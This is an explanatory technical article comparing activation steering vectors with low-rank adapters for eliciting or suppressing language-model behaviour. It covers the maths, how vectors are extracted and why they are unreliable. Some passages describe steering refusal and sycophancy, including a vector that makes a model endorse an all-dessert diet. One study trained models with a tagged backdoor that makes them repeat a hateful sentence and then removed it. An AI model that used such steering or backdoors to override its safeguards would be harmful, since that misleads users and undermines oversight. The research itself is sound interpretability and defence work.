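# Steering vectors and low-rank adapters compared as ways to elicit or suppress model behaviour

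## What steering vectors and low-rank adapters are

Steering vectors and low-rank adapters change how a trained language model behaves without retraining the whole model. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to the model's internal state while the model produces text. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), is a small trained correction to the model's weights. Researchers have used both to change a model's tone, how readily it agrees with the user and how accurately it answers test questions. A steering vector is much simpler than an adapter, which raises the question of how often it would have been enough.

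### Inside a language model

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers whose length is fixed for a given model (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, 12,288 in GPT-3). These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

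The *residual stream* is the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. The usual reference for the term is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. Early layers affect later ones through the residual stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that the models represent features in small subspaces of it, which later layers take as input. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, start from the stronger hypothesis that a property of the text, such as how loving or hateful it is, corresponds to a direction in this space that stays roughly the same across a broad class of inputs. If so, pushing the residual stream along that direction should produce more of the property. Steering relies on this hypothesis, though only on an approximate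 version of it, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations*, a comparison of ways to adapt language models.

A model's *weights* are the entries of the matrices by which its layers multiply their inputs. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text. *Activations*, including the residual stream, are the values the model computes from a particular text using those weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of examples, which adjusts the weights to make the wanted outputs more likely. In Ostermann and colleagues' scheme, fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations.

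### The two interventions

To steer a model, an experimenter picks a layer and a set of token positions and replaces the residual stream there:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector at one of the chosen positions, v is the steering vector, which has the same number of entries as h, and α is a number called the *strength*. Every later layer computes from h' instead of h. The vector v does not depend on the input. Turner and colleagues compare their steering vectors to "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input.

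The sign of the strength sets the direction of the change. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A user proposes eating only dessert at every meal and asks for an opinion. With the vector added to layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at strength 2, the reply calls this diet a great idea. At strength −2, the reply declines to recommend it and mentions sugar and fat. Too large a strength makes the output incoherent. When Turner and colleagues added a vector for talk of weddings to GPT-2-XL at strength 100, the output still mentioned weddings but no longer made sense.

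A steering vector is stored with a note of the layer, positions and strength to use. No part of the model is trained. An *extracted vector* comes directly from recorded activations, while a *trained vector* comes from gradient descent or reinforcement learning on the model's output. The only change at run time is adding the vector at each chosen position, and leaving it out restores the original model.

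A low-rank adapter changes a weight matrix:

W' = W + BA

If W maps inputs of length m to outputs of length n, then A is an r × m matrix and B is an n × r matrix, with r much smaller than m or n. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, keeps W frozen and trains only A and B. A starts at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and training begins from the original model. The paper also multiplies BA by a constant, α/r, which the formula above includes in B. This α is unrelated to steering strength.

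For an input x, the adapter changes the matrix's output from Wx to Wx + BAx. Multiplying x by A gives r numbers, which vary with the input. Multiplying by B then uses those numbers to weight the columns of B, which are r fixed directions, and adds the results. The number r is the adapter's *rank*, the number of independent output directions it can write to at that matrix. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) also notes that the change depends on the input, and adds that the resulting change in activations may have an effective rank well above r. That can be true of a whole adapted model, where many such changes accumulate and later layers transform them, but not at a single matrix, because BAx is always a combination of the r columns of B.

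An adapter stores two thin matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix W it modifies. A program can compute BAx alongside Wx at run time, or it can add BA to W beforehand, in which case the adapted model runs exactly as fast as the original. Subtracting BA recovers W, so an adapter is as removable as a steering vector, provided A and B have been kept.

The two methods also differ in scale, which the formulas don't show. Experimenters usually add a steering vector at one layer, but apply adapters to many matrices throughout the model. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which presents both formulas, uses rank-4 adapters on the attention output matrix of every layer that has one. Hu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers. Rank applies to each matrix separately, so even at rank 1 their adapter had 192 output directions across the model.

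### Eliciting, suppressing and teaching

Whether a single direction could be enough depends largely on the goal. People often conflate three goals when discussing either method, and a model that answers in French can illustrate each.

*Eliciting* a behaviour means intervening to make a model do something it is already able to do. For example, a model trained on plenty of French text will answer an English question about baking bread in English, although it could give the same recipe in French. An intervention that makes it answer in French elicits that behaviour. Turner and colleagues suspect that there is a large gap between what models can do and what people know how to get out of them, which they call an "elicitation overhang".

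If a user asks the same model a question in French but the operator wants only English answers, stopping the model from answering in French is *suppressing* a behaviour. For some vectors, this is eliciting with the sign reversed. If v is the average activation on French text minus the average on English text, subtracting v moves the model towards English. Subtracting a vector taken from French text alone may not, because moving away from French is not the same as moving towards English. The choice of contrast can decide whether a vector works at all. On GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues list a vector for "Love" as a failure, while "Love" minus "Hate" succeeded. A model that has stopped answering in French may still be able to write it. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the ability remains. An adapter may have damaged the ability, and the model's answers to ordinary questions can't show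 whether it has.

The last case is a model whose training text held no French. Making it answer in French is *teaching*, because the vocabulary and grammar must come from outside the model. Turner and colleagues doubt that activation engineering, their name for steering and related methods, can teach a model a new skill, and they describe fine-tuning as more flexible. In a footnote, Hu and colleagues consider a task in a different language from the one used in pre-training, and concede that retraining the entire model could certainly beat an adapter of small rank. Neither group ran the experiment, but their remarks make it plausible that steering vectors are the least able to supply something new, low-rank adapters are somewhat more able, and full fine-tuning is the most able.

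The distinction is clear with French because anyone can check whether a model writes it, but it is harder to draw for most abilities. If a model succeeds when given a well-made prompt, it has the ability, but failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With six worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 40.6%, not far above guessing among the three possible answers. With rank-1 adapters on two matrices per layer, it scored 91.3%. The paper has one piece of direct evidence on whether the adapter taught the task or elicited it, and it leans towards eliciting. Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 update with the original weights in a single attention matrix at the 48th layer, and found that the update amplified directions already present but weak there by a factor of about 21.5. They suggest that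 adapters may strengthen features that pre-training had "learned but not emphasized". They are right to hedge this claim with "potentially", since the evidence comes from one matrix in one model.

A steering vector of a few thousand numbers cannot hold a French dictionary, so if adding it makes a model answer new questions in fluent French, the French must have been in the weights. The inference is weaker if the questions were also used to find the vector. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used gradient descent to find vectors of at most 768 numbers that each made a frozen GPT-2 reproduce one chosen sentence almost perfectly, at lengths of up to 128 tokens. They argue that such vectors draw on the model and do not simply memorise the sentence. Even so, a vector fitted to one output can evidently carry much of the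 information specific to that output, so a claim to have elicited a general ability needs evidence from new examples.

### Where the two methods came from

LoRA was designed to reduce the storage and memory that fine-tuning requires. Full fine-tuning produces a new model as large as the original for every task, which for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 meant 350 gigabytes each time. Training at that scale also needed more memory than most laboratories could spare. Less demanding methods existed by 2021, but Hu and colleagues at Microsoft saw problems with the two main ones. Inserting small extra layers slowed the model down when it served one request at a time, and training a set of artificial prompt tokens used up room in the input and was hard to optimise. They guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank even when its weight matrices do not. Their adapters for GPT-3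 took up about 35 megabytes and matched or beat full fine-tuning on the three tasks they tried.

Steering has older origins and a different motive. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to early image generators, in which moving an internal vector along a line could change a facial expression, and to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit in a text model that controlled the sentiment of the output when researchers fixed its value. Subramani and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2. They hypothesised that the frozen model already contains the information needed to produce a target sentence, and that the right vector can bring it out. They recovered target sentences almost perfectly when they added the vector in the middle layers, but poorly at the input embeddings and almost never at the end of the network. They also subtracted the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the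 average for positive ones, and adding the difference changed a description of desserts from "bland" to "tasty".

Their method needed a separate round of gradient descent for each sentence. Turner and colleagues avoided this optimisation with *activation addition*, which runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and uses the difference between their activations as the steering vector. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL brought wedding-related words into more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. Anyone able to run a model could use this technique, because it didn't require the memory and machinery of training.

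The difference in activations between two prompts includes much that is unrelated to the intended behaviour. Later in 2023, Panickssery and colleagues therefore averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs, each a multiple-choice question with two opposite answers, and added the result at every position after the user's prompt. This method, which they named *contrastive activation addition*, shifted all seven behaviours they tested in Llama 2 Chat, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. Making a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

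That ten-minute run is one of the few early comparisons between the two lines of work, and it fine-tuned the entire model rather than using a low-rank adapter. Turner and colleagues had left fine-tuning out of their toxicity tests, saying they were interested in lighter interventions. As late as 2026, Ostermann and colleagues wrote that most studies compared steering methods with one another or with prompting.

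Steering vectors and low-rank adapters are closely related. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), on image and video generators, describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) treats a sparse kind of adapter as a sum of several such vectors, where the input determines which ones apply. *Constitutional adapters* starts from a steering vector and varies its size from token to token, to reduce the unwanted effects of adding the same vector everywhere. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found adapters whose output almost always lay along a single line, on both related and unrelated text.

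If an adapter has learned to add nearly the same thing to every input, it isn't using its ability to respond to the input, and a plain vector might replace it. This may be the case when an operator wants every question answered in French. If the operator wants French for customers in Quebec and English for everyone else, the change has to depend on the input, and adding a constant vector works only if the later layers happen to treat the two groups differently. For most behaviours that people care about, it isn't obvious which case applies, so experiments are needed to find out when one fixed direction can do what a trained adapter does.

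## How the two interventions are related mathematically

A rank-1 adapter is the smallest possible low-rank adapter, and it already resembles a steering vector. At rank 1, the matrix A has a single row, a, and B has a single column, b. For an input x, the adapter adds

BAx = (a·x)b

to the output of the matrix it modifies. The dot product a·x multiplies the matching entries of a and x and sums the results, so it is a single number. Whatever the input, the adapter pushes along the same line, the one through b, and the input determines only the size and sign of the push. A rank-1 adapter is therefore a vector with an input-dependent strength, and a steering vector is the case in which that strength is constant.

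An adapter of rank r adds r such terms, so different inputs can receive pushes in different directions.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes both methods as one formula. A layer with weights W and bias c computes Wx + c from its input x, and an intervention changes this to (W + ΔW)x + (c + Δc). A low-rank adapter changes only W, and a steering vector changes only c. If W maps m numbers to n numbers, a steering vector has n parameters and a rank-r adapter has r(m + n).

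### Splitting an adapter's effect

How closely an adapter resembles a constant vector depends on how much its output varies over the inputs it receives. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measure this by splitting the output in two. Write ΔW for BA and μ for the average input. Since x = μ + (x − μ), and multiplying by a matrix distributes over addition,

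ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

The first term, the *shared component*, is the same for every input, and the second, the *input-dependent part*, averages to zero. No other split has these two properties, because if ΔWx equals a constant plus something that averages to zero, averaging both sides shows that the constant is ΔWμ.

The *energy* of a set of vectors is their average squared length. With E standing for the average over inputs,

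E‖ΔWx‖² = ‖ΔWμ‖² + E‖ΔW(x − μ)‖²

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, which is zero because the input-dependent part averages to zero. The energies of the two parts therefore add up to the total. ΔWμ is also the constant with the smallest mean squared distance from the adapter's output, so no constant can account for a larger share of the total energy.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the share can vary. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2). The adapter takes the first entry of its input, doubles it, and adds the result along the second axis. The input (3, 1) receives 6, and (3.2, −1) receives 6.4. Their average, 6.2, is within 0.2 of both. The total energy is (6² + 6.4²)/2 = 38.48, of which the constant holds 6.2² = 38.44, or 99.9%. The same adapter gives very different results on other pairs of inputs:

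| Inputs | Added along the second axis | Best constant | Constant's share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3.2, −1) | 6 and 6.4 | 6.2 | 99.9% |
| (3, 1) and (1, 1) | 6 and 2 | 4 | 80% |
| (3, 1) and (−3, 1) | 6 and −6 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, any constant push that helps one input hurts the other, so the best constant is zero. Since a and b are the same in all three rows, the share depends on both the adapter and its inputs, and an adapter that looks constant on one set of prompts may not on another.

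The middle row shows that a constant can hold a high share of the energy and still differ substantially from the adapter on individual inputs. A constant of 4 holds 80% of the energy, but it gives one input a third less than the adapter would and the other twice as much. Trained adapters are in roughly this range, with an average share of 89% in Gröger and colleagues' measurements. The effect of the remaining variation depends on what later layers do with it, so the energy share alone doesn't show whether a constant would produce the same behaviour.

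Gröger and colleagues therefore test the behaviour directly. They estimate μ at the last token of prompts outside the adapter's training data, then replace ΔWx with ΔWμ at every adapted matrix and every position. *First-Order Steering* (2026) also derives vectors from adapters, by fitting one constant to a sample of activations. However, the average is not always the best constant. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* reports that, in one image generator trained to render text, adding the average change in activations recovered 21.5% of the improvement, while constants fitted to the trained model's output recovered 94.4%.

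### Is a steering vector just a rank-1 adapter?

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, remark that one can view a change to activations as a rank-1 LoRA update "constrained to a single direction". This is right about the output, since both methods push along one fixed line, and it can be nearly right about the whole intervention. Suppose that every vector x entering a matrix has a first entry close to 3. If a = (1/3, 0, …, 0), then a·x is always close to 1, and setting b to a steering vector v gives an adapter that adds almost exactly v each time, without any training.

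A low-rank adapter without a bias cannot add the same nonzero vector for every possible input, as a steering vector does. The adapter multiplies its input by a matrix ΔW, so a zero input gives a zero output, and doubling the input doubles the output. Appending an entry that always equals 1 to every input, and letting the adapter select that entry, would produce a constant, but this is only another way of writing a bias.

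*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves a theorem with the same structure for steering through a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Assuming local linearity, this steering is equivalent to a restricted LoRA-style update of the next weight matrix plus a bias term. When the steering vector v is constant, only the bias term Wv remains, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv.

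The comparison also leaves out where in the model each intervention acts. The vector b is a direction in the output space of the matrix the adapter modifies. If that matrix computes attention queries, which help determine the positions a token takes information from, b is not a direction in the residual stream and affects it only through the attention step. As *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* notes, only adapters on the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward steps add to the residual stream directly. Rank also applies to each matrix separately, so replacing a rank-1 LoRA that modifies several matrices may take many vectors.

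Adila and colleagues isolated the effect of letting the strength vary with the input. They trained both a constant vector and a rank-1 adapter at the output of every layer, in four models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on six reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. Depending on the model, the constant vectors averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, and the rank-1 adapters 0.9 to 2.8 points below. The adapters did better than the vectors in three models and marginally worse in the fourth, so varying the strength was useful here, though the differences were mostly small.

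*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) likewise suggests that adding the same vector at every token may limit performance, and tests this by replacing that constant vector with a rank-4 adapter on the output matrix of each feed-forward step. Gröger and colleagues instead think a constant vector is enough for most tasks because the base model already has the relevant ability, and the algebra is compatible with both positions.

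### Weight changes and activation shifts to first order

Fine-tuning usually changes several matrices with nonlinear functions between them, so the algebra for one matrix no longer covers the whole effect. Adila and colleagues work out when a shift in activations can reproduce it. Consider a feed-forward step that computes

y(h) = W₂φ(W₁h)

where φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Write φ′ for the slope of φ and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. Adding a small vector Δh to the input changes the output by approximately

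W₂[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ W₁Δh]

Changing the weights by small amounts ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ changes the output by approximately

W₂[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ ΔW₁h] + ΔW₂φ(W₁h)

The bracketed terms agree if W₁Δh = ΔW₁h. The last term comes from changing the second matrix and has no counterpart in the steering formula. The feed-forward steps in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use two input matrices instead of one, but the result of the comparison is the same. Adila and colleagues conclude that a shift added after the feed-forward step can account for changes that a shift before it cannot, because it can include the second-matrix term directly.

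The approximation ignores terms that grow with the square of the change, so it holds only for small changes, and Adila and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail for large ones. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence of where it fails. They scaled vectors and adapters up and down in two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. A model's preference for the target concept grew in proportion to the scale only when the scale was small, and then levelled off. Adila and colleagues defend the approximation by noting that adding a nonlinear function to their adapters brought little benefit on a commonsense benchmark in models of 1.7 billion parameters or more. This suggests that a linear adapter is flexible enough, but it doesn't show that the adapter's changes are small.

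More importantly for steering vectors, the shift that satisfies W₁Δh = ΔW₁h generally differs from one h to the next. The result therefore relates a weight change to an *input-dependent* shift and doesn't imply that a constant vector can replace an adapter. The paper's main method, though labelled steering, computes the shift from h using two thin matrices, much as a LoRA does. At rank 8, this method came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average while training at most 0.04% as many parameters, but those figures are not evidence about constant vectors.

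#### Before or after the skip connection

Each layer adds the results of its attention and feed-forward steps to the vector it received, which a *skip connection* carries forward unchanged. Adila and colleagues argue for placing the adapter after this sum. An adapter placed just before the sum receives only the feed-forward result, which in a Llama model on one benchmark had 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the layer's output. An adapter placed after it also receives the attention result and the original vector. If the feed-forward result were always zero, only the adapter after the sum could respond differently to different inputs.

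A linear adapter placed after the sum may only approximate one placed before it, because it cannot always separate the feed-forward output from the other terms. The error is small when examples with similar feed-forward outputs also have similar full residual streams. For a constant vector v, neither placement has an advantage, since adding v to one term of a sum has the same effect as adding it to the total.

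Weight changes and activation shifts can also express different functions. Suppose a one-dimensional layer outputs x + F(x), where x arrives through the skip connection and F(x) comes from the feed-forward step. Changing the feed-forward output weights can rescale F(x) but not x. A linear adapter after the sum rescales both together. If F is nonlinear, neither change alone can produce 2x + F(x), but the two together can, by halving F(x) and then doubling the sum. A steering vector can only add a constant to x + F(x).

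Adila and colleagues found that the two interventions tend to learn the same thing when trained together, so they forced the interventions' outputs into perpendicular directions. The resulting method was strictly better than every alternative in three of nine model-benchmark pairs, by at most 0.6 points. Combining the interventions does add expressiveness, but this brought little benefit on these tests.

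### Bias tuning, ReFT and sparse adapters

*Bias-only tuning*, which trains a model's existing biases, is one of several methods that lie between a constant vector and an ordinary adapter. A steering vector amounts to a change of bias, so the two methods are identical if the bias is the last thing a layer adds to the residual stream. Otherwise the change passes through the rest of the layer before reaching the residual stream. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, note that this also alters the gradients, so training can arrive at different solutions.

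Few current models have a bias in the right place. Of the 18 models that Gröger and colleagues studied, 13 have no biases in their layers, and the other five, all from the Qwen2.5 family, have them only inside the attention step. Some of these biases add the same vector to the attention result for every input, but that vector's effect on the feed-forward step of the same layer depends on the input. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in the layer design used by 16 of the 18 models, no change to the attention parameters can shift the layer's output by the same nonzero vector for all inputs. The proof does not rule out an approximately constant shift.

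*Representation fine-tuning*, or ReFT, trains a function that edits the residual stream and leaves the weights alone. In the notation used here, the version that Wu and colleagues test, LoReFT, computes

h' = h + Rᵀ(Ph + c − Rh)

LoReFT changes h to h + Rᵀ(Ph + c − Rh), where the r rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors and Rᵀ is its transpose. Rh gives the current coordinates of h along those vectors, and Ph + c gives the coordinates that replace them. If P equals R, Ph and Rh cancel and the edit adds the constant Rᵀc, which is a steering vector. If P is zero, the edit sets the coordinates to fixed values. For example, with r = 1, R = (0, 1), P = 0 and c = 5, the inputs (3, 1) and (3, −1) both become (3, 5), whereas adding 5 along the second axis gives (3, 6) and (3, 4). LoReFT can therefore reproduce a steering vector exactly, which an ordinary LoRA cannot. It also differs in where it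 acts, since Wu and colleagues apply it only to prompt tokens.

TopKLoRA, a sparse adapter, makes the input's role more explicit. It computes Ax, replaces negative entries with zero, keeps only the k largest and multiplies the result by B. Each row of A acts as a condition, and the matching column of B is the steering vector that the adapter adds when the condition holds. In the earlier example, an ordinary rank-1 adapter gave the input (3, 1) a push of 6 and the input (−3, 1) a push of −6. Replacing negative entries with zero changes the second push to 0, so the adapter adds the vector only for the first input.

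An ordinary adapter of rank above 1 can't be read in the same way, as a list of r conditions and r vectors, because the list is not unique. For any invertible r × r matrix M, replacing B by BM⁻¹ and A by MA leaves BA unchanged but gives different rows and columns. The individual directions therefore have no fixed meaning, although the space they span does. In TopKLoRA, the nonlinear steps remove nearly all of this freedom, so only the order of the pairs and an overall scale can still change.

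*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* tests whether these pairs are useful units on a behaviour that must depend on the input. Three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained to follow instructions normally, but to repeat a hateful sentence whenever a certain tag came before the prompt. The adapters were then searched for a small set of pairs responsible for the sentence. Setting those pairs to zero removed the sentence on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the tag. When the adapter covered several layers, the model still followed instructions about as well as one that had never learned the behaviour. In ordinary adapters of the same rank, the equivalent sets included at least half the adapter. The result supports treating the pairs as conditional steering vectors, at least for a behaviour with such a clear trigger.

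### Why a constant push can have different effects

A constant steering vector adds the same amount to the activations for every model input, but the later layers are nonlinear, so its effect on the output can differ between inputs. Suppose a later unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the vector raises the unit's input by 2. If the unit's input goes from −5 to −3, its output stays at zero. If it goes from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1, and if it goes from 3 to 5, the output rises by 2.

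Gröger and colleagues give a general formula for the effect of a steering vector. If the later layers compute a function G of the activation h, adding a small vector v to h changes the output by approximately J(h)v, where J(h) is the matrix of G's partial derivatives at h. Because v is constant and J(h) depends on the input, all differences in the vector's effect across inputs come from the frozen model.

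Attention is one way a constant vector can have effects that depend on the prompt. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* describes constant vectors that made the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium better at rendering whatever words were requested in the prompt, although the vectors held no information about the prompt. When the image tokens instead took their information about the text from the unsteered model, with everything else unchanged, most of the improvement disappeared, so the vectors had worked mainly by changing what the image tokens took from the text.

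Multiplication inside a layer can make the same constant push have opposite effects on different inputs. The inputs (3, 1) and (−3, 1) needed pushes of 6 and −6, which no single constant could supply. If a later layer multiplies the two entries of each input together, the products are 3 and −3. Adding 2 to the second entry of both inputs changes these products to 9 and −9, which are changes of 6 and −6. The feed-forward steps of many current models contain such multiplications, although one of the two factors first passes through a nonlinear function. A constant that can't reproduce an adapter's output at one matrix may therefore reproduce its effect on the final answer, provided the frozen layers already perform the right computation.

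## Directions computed from recorded activations

Extracting a vector from recorded activations is quick, but the calculation does not test whether adding the vector will produce the intended behaviour. These vectors work well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others. Even a vector that works on average can have the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs.

### From examples to a vector

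An experimenter starts by collecting examples that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for short-sightedness, with a question offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. One copy of the question ends with the letter of the impatient answer, and another with the letter of the patient one. If the impatient answer were always B, the vector would partly represent the letter B, so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomise which letter goes with which answer.

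Other contrasts are less closely matched. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, compares 72 responses that one model wrote to include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with 72 ordinary responses from the model to be steered. The two groups differ in author and subject as well as in the concept, and some of that difference can end up in the vector. Researchers can also compare the activations of a fine-tuned model and its base model on the same text.

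The experimenter then runs the model on every example and saves the residual stream at one layer and position. For Braun's pairs, that position is the answer letter. The two copies are identical before that letter, and each activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so earlier activations would show no difference. If the contrast is in an instruction instead, such as a request to be short-sighted, the experimenter can record at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

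The prompts used to compute a steering vector have a large effect on its direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. The cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Braun and colleagues suggest that prompts with and without the answer give different vectors partly because choosing an answer letter and continuing after it require different computations.

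Tan and colleagues tested every layer on a tenth of each dataset, held out from the training and test examples, and chose layer 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. These layers were best for almost all the datasets they checked, including those on which steering worked worst, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures.

Adding examples beyond a certain number usually changes the vector's direction only slightly. In most of Braun's 36 datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500 pairs. The 150 pairs were among the 500, so the similarity is slightly higher than it would be with fresh examples.

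The last choice is the steering strength, which also has to be tested on held-out prompts. For each concept, Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths on ten instructions, pick the best strength on five, and report its score on the other five. The score on the first five would be too high if the chosen strength happened to suit those instructions.

### Four ways to compute the direction

Write H₊ for the activations from examples with the behaviour and H₋ for those from examples without it, and let m₊ and m₋ be their averages. The *difference of means* is

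v = m₊ − m₋

At strength 1, adding v moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. The other methods give only a direction, usually of length 1, so the experimenter has to find a suitable scale separately. Tan and colleagues prefer the difference of means partly for this reason.

The *first principal component of the positive set* is the unit vector w that maximises

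Σ (w·(h − m₊))²

where the sum runs over the activations h in H₊. This is the direction along which the positive examples vary most. The formula doesn't use the negative examples at all.

*Linear artificial tomography*, or LAT, works with differences between activations. In Wu and colleagues' version, a program pairs up activations from both groups at random, and scales each difference to length 1:

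δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ)/‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

The steering direction is the first principal component of these differences.

A *linear probe* is a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart. It gives an activation h the probability σ(w·h) of being positive, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training chooses w to minimise the average of

−y log σ(w·h) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·h))

where y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The probe's weights w then serve as the steering direction. This does involve gradient descent, but only on recorded activations and labels, and never on the model's output.

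The methods can give completely different directions. Suppose the positive activations are (2, 10) and (2, −10), and the negative ones are (0, 10) and (0, −10). The behaviour adds 2 to the first coordinate, while the second coordinate varies for unrelated reasons, such as the topic of the question. The positive mean is (2, 0) and the negative mean is (0, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which matches the behaviour's effect. Subtracting the positive mean from the positive examples leaves (0, 10) and (0, −10). These vary only along the second axis, so their first principal component is (0, 1), which is unrelated to the behaviour.

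Matched pairs fix this. Subtracting each negative example from the positive example with the same second coordinate gives (2, 0) both times, and the principal component of these differences is the first axis. This works only if the program doesn't first centre the differences by subtracting their average, which standard software for principal components does by default. The average is (2, 0), so centring would leave two zero vectors and no direction to find.

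Random pairs are less reliable, because two of the three ways to divide these four points into pairs give the second axis even without centring. This may help explain why LAT and the principal component of the positive set detected concepts much less accurately than the difference of means in Wu and colleagues' tests.

The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) describe the same line. An experimenter who picks the wrong sign will suppress the behaviour instead of eliciting it. Comparing the two groups' average positions along the line shows which sign points towards the positive examples.

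A model can pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt without any training, and some steering vectors are computed from its activations on such examples. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, compared two kinds in Llama-2-7B-Chat. A *function vector* comes from the attention heads (the separate units within an attention step) that contribute most to the task. An *in-context vector* comes from overall differences in activations between contrasting examples. Function vectors did better on precise tasks such as naming a country's capital, while in-context vectors did better at making text less toxic or more positive. Function vectors made sentiment worse.

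The in-context vectors had one advantage in the comparison, because Brumley and colleagues tuned their strength but could not tune that of the function vectors. Adding the function vectors at two middle layers improved their results on the tone tasks by up to 21%, so some of the gap between the two methods was due to where the function vectors were added.

### Failures from one input to the next

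Early evaluations mostly reported a vector's average effect, which can hide opposite effects on different inputs. Tan and colleagues were the first to examine these effects systematically. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets covering personality traits, political and religious views, and attitudes relevant to AI safety, and steered the Llama and Qwen models at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question they measured the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They defined *steerability* as the slope of this difference against steering strength. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

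In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, meaning the vector pushed the model's answers the wrong way. A vector with no consistent effect would also do this on about half of the questions, so a rate near 50% suggests an ineffective vector more than a reversed one. But in some datasets the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero, which is hard to explain as noise.

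The format of the answers explained part of the variation, though in many datasets most of it remained unexplained. Some vectors worked much better when the wanted answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or B rather than A, although the training examples contained equal numbers of each. Balancing the examples removes the letter from the average difference, but the later layers can still respond differently to the vector on the two kinds of question.

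Braun and colleagues found similar failures on 36 datasets with the same Llama model. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and on 3% to 50% of those in individual datasets. Improving the examples didn't solve the problem, since all seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that worked on average and none was clearly better than the rest. The behaviour being steered seems to matter more. Tan and colleagues found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

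These rates count any movement in the wrong direction, even one too small to change the model's answer. They also come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't directly measure how often a steered model would write the wrong kind of reply.

### Predicting which vectors will fail

The activations used to build a vector partly predict whether steering with it will fail. Braun tested two measures. *Alignment* is the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. *Separation* is the distance between the two groups' means along the vector, divided by the typical spread within a group. Datasets with high alignment and separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

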